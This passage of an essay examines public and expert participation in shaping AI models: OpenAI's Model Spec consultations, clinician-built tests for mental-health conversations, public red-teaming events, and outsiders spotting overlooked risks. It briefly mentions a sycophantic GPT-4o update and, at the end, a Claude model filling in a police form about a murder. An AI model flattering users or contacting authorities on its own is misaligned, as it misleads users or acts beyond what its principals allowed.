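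Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He considers them similar in philosophy and in practice, so changes made in 2025 may well have survived. It would be hard to prove that those changes came from the public, though. For example, the new Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default, and the 2025 participants largely agreed with OpenAI's principles on objectivity, but OpenAI already had those principles before it asked them.

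A stronger hint of the consultation's influence came much sooner, in October 2025, two months after OpenAI published it. OpenAI changed the Spec so that models would pay closer attention to indirect signals of self-harm, a point its researcher had drawn from the participants. OpenAI described the change as making a longstanding goal more explicit and did not credit the consultation, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

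OpenAI says it has made many changes to its Model Spec because of public feedback. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. If OpenAI published which comments led to which changes, outsiders could check how much their feedback had influenced the Spec.

Some outsiders would probably have had opinions on another change in the 2026 revision. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He regrets the move, though it may make little practical difference. People who run police tip lines know how an AI agent's side effects can harm them, but they are unlikely to be among 1,000 people recruited to rank chatbot answers.

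### Clinicians and people in distress

When testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off, OpenAI had no release test that could confirm this. Six months later, it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, and clinicians had helped it write such tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal answers, analysed or rated the models' answers, or advised on the general approach.

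In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model is supposed to take the fear seriously while saying plainly that no aircraft can do this, then suggest ways to calm down and people to contact. A programmer might well write an answer that played along, or one that contradicted the user so flatly that they stopped talking.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

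| Subject of the conversation | Drop in poor answers in everyday use, by OpenAI's estimate | Good answers in automated tests, before and after | Drop in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

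The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing of the three, because they don't depend on software applying OpenAI's own definition of a good answer. They show smaller improvements than OpenAI's estimates for everyday use, but the two aren't directly comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. OpenAI also doesn't say how many poor answers there were to begin with. A drop of 39 per cent could be from 50 poor answers per 100 difficult conversations to about 30, or from 10 to about 6.

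Clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI calls this "fair", but chance could account for much of it if the clinicians approved most answers. Two clinicians who each approved 80 per cent of answers at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the approval rate, so readers can't tell how far the clinicians shared a standard.

The raters disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers. In those cases, a company that trains a model on their ratings has to side with some raters over others. One psychiatrist may think a chatbot should mention a crisis line as soon as someone sounds hopeless, while another may think that doing so immediately will make the person feel dismissed. Neither is making a technical mistake, and an engineer isn't qualified to decide between them.

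OpenAI chose the areas of concern, and the clinicians then confirmed that these were sensible. The clinicians therefore mainly described what a good answer looks like and how often the model gave one. They had less chance to notice a missing concern than the clinical officers who helped redesign AI Consult in Nairobi, because those officers used the tool on their own patients all day.

The people in distress had an even smaller role. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs that they may be planning suicide. That would be 750,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had that spring. OpenAI studied conversations like theirs and mentions user research, but it describes no formal role for anyone who had been through such a crisis. Such people might have disagreed with the clinicians about which answers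 helped.

### Public red teaming

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would let the public test their language models at DEF CON, the world's largest annual computer security conference. That August, visitors tried to get the models to give false or harmful answers. Similar events involved different kinds of participants. Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge launched in July 2023, collected the public's methods for making image generators produce unsafe pictures. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Project had specialists question five leading models about elections. The next month, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined testing for faults with discussion of how the technology might be useful in Black people's lives.

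The term *experimental publics* describes the temporary groups that such events bring together to test a technology while people still disagree about what counts as a fault and who is entitled to decide. Conventional red teamers usually start with a list of things the model mustn't do, but a member of an experimental public may object to the list itself. Someone testing the medical chatbot might complain that it keeps advising people to see their family doctor in the morning, when no practice in her town has taken new patients for a year. That advice is useless to her, though no safety filter would flag it.

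A developer can use her complaint *instrumentally*, by turning it into a training example or adding it to a count of failures. People can also use it *deliberatively*, to start a public debate about whether the company should offer medical advice in places without a doctor. It can serve both purposes, but a company that collects it only as data is unlikely to hold that debate.

The journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey had a version of this dispute in America a century ago. Lippmann thought modern life had become too complicated for ordinary citizens to have an informed opinion on every public question, and wanted experts to do more of the governing. Dewey replied that most people don't need the skill to investigate a problem themselves, as long as they can tell the experts what they require and judge how the experts' findings bear on their common concerns. The Greenwood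 event was somewhat like Dewey's approach, since it asked people what they wanted from AI as well as how AI failed.

The format of an event also limits what people can find. A visitor with a short turn at a keyboard can trick a model into giving bomb-making instructions, but can't discover that the model becomes more flattering over three months of conversation. Participants could show that a model had failed, but they couldn't require anyone to fix it.

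### Advice without a veto

None of these exercises gave participants a binding say over whether a company released, delayed or withdrew a model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 project in which the terms were especially clear. 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public, and OpenAI had agreed to take part in a discussion and to "consider and respond to" the results. The participants wanted regulation, and they cared more about good governance than about any specific risk.

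Critics of participation without power have good reason to cite cases like this, because a company can consult 1,000 people, adopt the suggestions it likes and advertise the result as democratic. Supporters can reply that the advice sometimes changes a product, which is better than no advice, and that 1,000 people picked by a survey firm have no mandate to bind anyone. Both can be right. The lack of a mandate is a reason not to let a survey decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't mean the company should decide alone.

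Another defence is that the decisions are too technical for the public. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) replies that public deliberation is mainly for questions of politics and value, though it accepts that these can't be fully separated from technical ones. Participants in a deliberation typically spend some of their time learning about the subject and questioning experts, so they would have a chance to hear about the danger of tailored political messages before giving an opinion. OpenAI's participants did not have that chance.

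The foundation says randomly selected groups have a good record even in highly technical fields, and cites exercises run by Sciencewise, a publicly funded body in Britain. But it offers no measure of how good their decisions were. Even if the groups gave sensible advice, that wouldn't show how well they would do with a veto, when companies would have much more reason to lobby their members. For a group to have a binding say, a law or contract would have to specify beforehand which decision the group controls and what happens if the company ignores it.

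### Pay, samples and averages

Participants often work for little or nothing. Huang and colleagues paid the people who compared their models at least California's minimum wage, then $15.50 an hour, but the outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case were volunteers. A company that gets skilled work free saves money at the workers' expense, and it will mostly hear from people who can afford to work unpaid. But some reviewers prefer not to take a developer's money because they might then hesitate to criticise the developer. Payment from a public fund or an independent body would address both concerns.

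The samples are also less representative than they sound. The survey firm in Anthropic's exercise couldn't balance the participants by race, and the researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, at a time when 42 per cent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT. The researchers say they screened people because a pilot without screening had produced poor data. OpenAI accepted only people who could read English, although participants could explain their choices in their own language.

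How much a sample's composition matters depends on what the participants contribute. One person can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin, even if the sample she belongs to is unrepresentative. But composition matters a great deal when the sample judges a risk acceptable, because the people left out may be the ones who would bear it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that combining people's answers into the collective constitution amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this, since a statement needed support in both groups. But software formed those groups from voting patterns. Wheelchair users who voted like everyone else on most statements would not have formed their own group, and the method would not have specially protected them on the few statements that mattered most to them. The principle on disability got into the constitution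 because most other people supported it too.

Selecting the statements that both groups like also removes the disputes. Huang and colleagues found little disagreement overall, with a typical statement getting about seven votes in favour for every one against. Some of this agreement probably comes from the statements themselves, because hardly anyone will vote against an AI being respectful. People are more likely to disagree when respect conflicts with something else, such as telling a user that his business plan is hopeless. OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in its exercise, where people judged answers without weighing one principle against another. It also says that disagreements can reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone. Both teams published their data, so other researchers can at least look for the disagreements that the final documents leave out.

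### Problems that specialists had missed

The clearest case of outsiders noticing what specialists had overlooked comes from rural Togo. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who was eligible for emergency cash. Kahn and Kohli's *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* describes research into the privacy risks. Experts had written about surveillance, consent and the possibility of identifying people from anonymous records, but villagers worried about what would happen if their spouses or neighbours saw the data.

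The researchers nearly missed this as well. They first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone records, and often got blank stares. They then used pictures and stories to explain what the records contain, and asked how people would feel if a spouse, the village, the government or a researcher could see theirs. The villagers had a lot to say. A company that stopped after the first round of interviews might have concluded that ordinary people have nothing to contribute on data privacy.

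The villagers and the experts had each noticed real risks that the other group hadn't raised, and Kahn and Kohli don't think the villagers were right and the experts wrong. The villagers couldn't have told the government how easily someone might identify a person from anonymous records. An engineer who had solved that problem perfectly could still have designed a system that showed a husband his wife's calls.

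The evidence from the AI companies is weaker. Americans outside Anthropic included accessibility in their list of principles, while the company's staff had no specific principle about it, and the resulting model was less biased about disability. The omission was real, but noticing it didn't take rare knowledge. The suggestion about indirect signs of suicidal intent was useful, but a researcher at OpenAI had to infer it. Clinicians improved the answers to people in distress, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that they identified a kind of harm the company hadn't already listed.

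None of these exercises was designed to find out what outsiders add. A developer could test this by asking its own safety team to list everything that might go wrong with a product, and separately asking a group of nurses, patients or teachers to do the same. Other people, who didn't know which list an item came from, would then judge which problems were real and how serious they were. The number of serious problems that appeared only on the outsiders' list would measure their value as a source of evidence. A second team of engineers should also make a list, since any fresh group might notice something new.

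Specialists can also discard a good question because it doesn't fit the technology of the day. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, moderators removed a statement that an AI should report illegal activity. They considered it irrelevant because a chatbot couldn't report anything. Three years later, a Claude model filled in a police form about a murder, and Anthropic had to work out what its models should do when they can contact the authorities.
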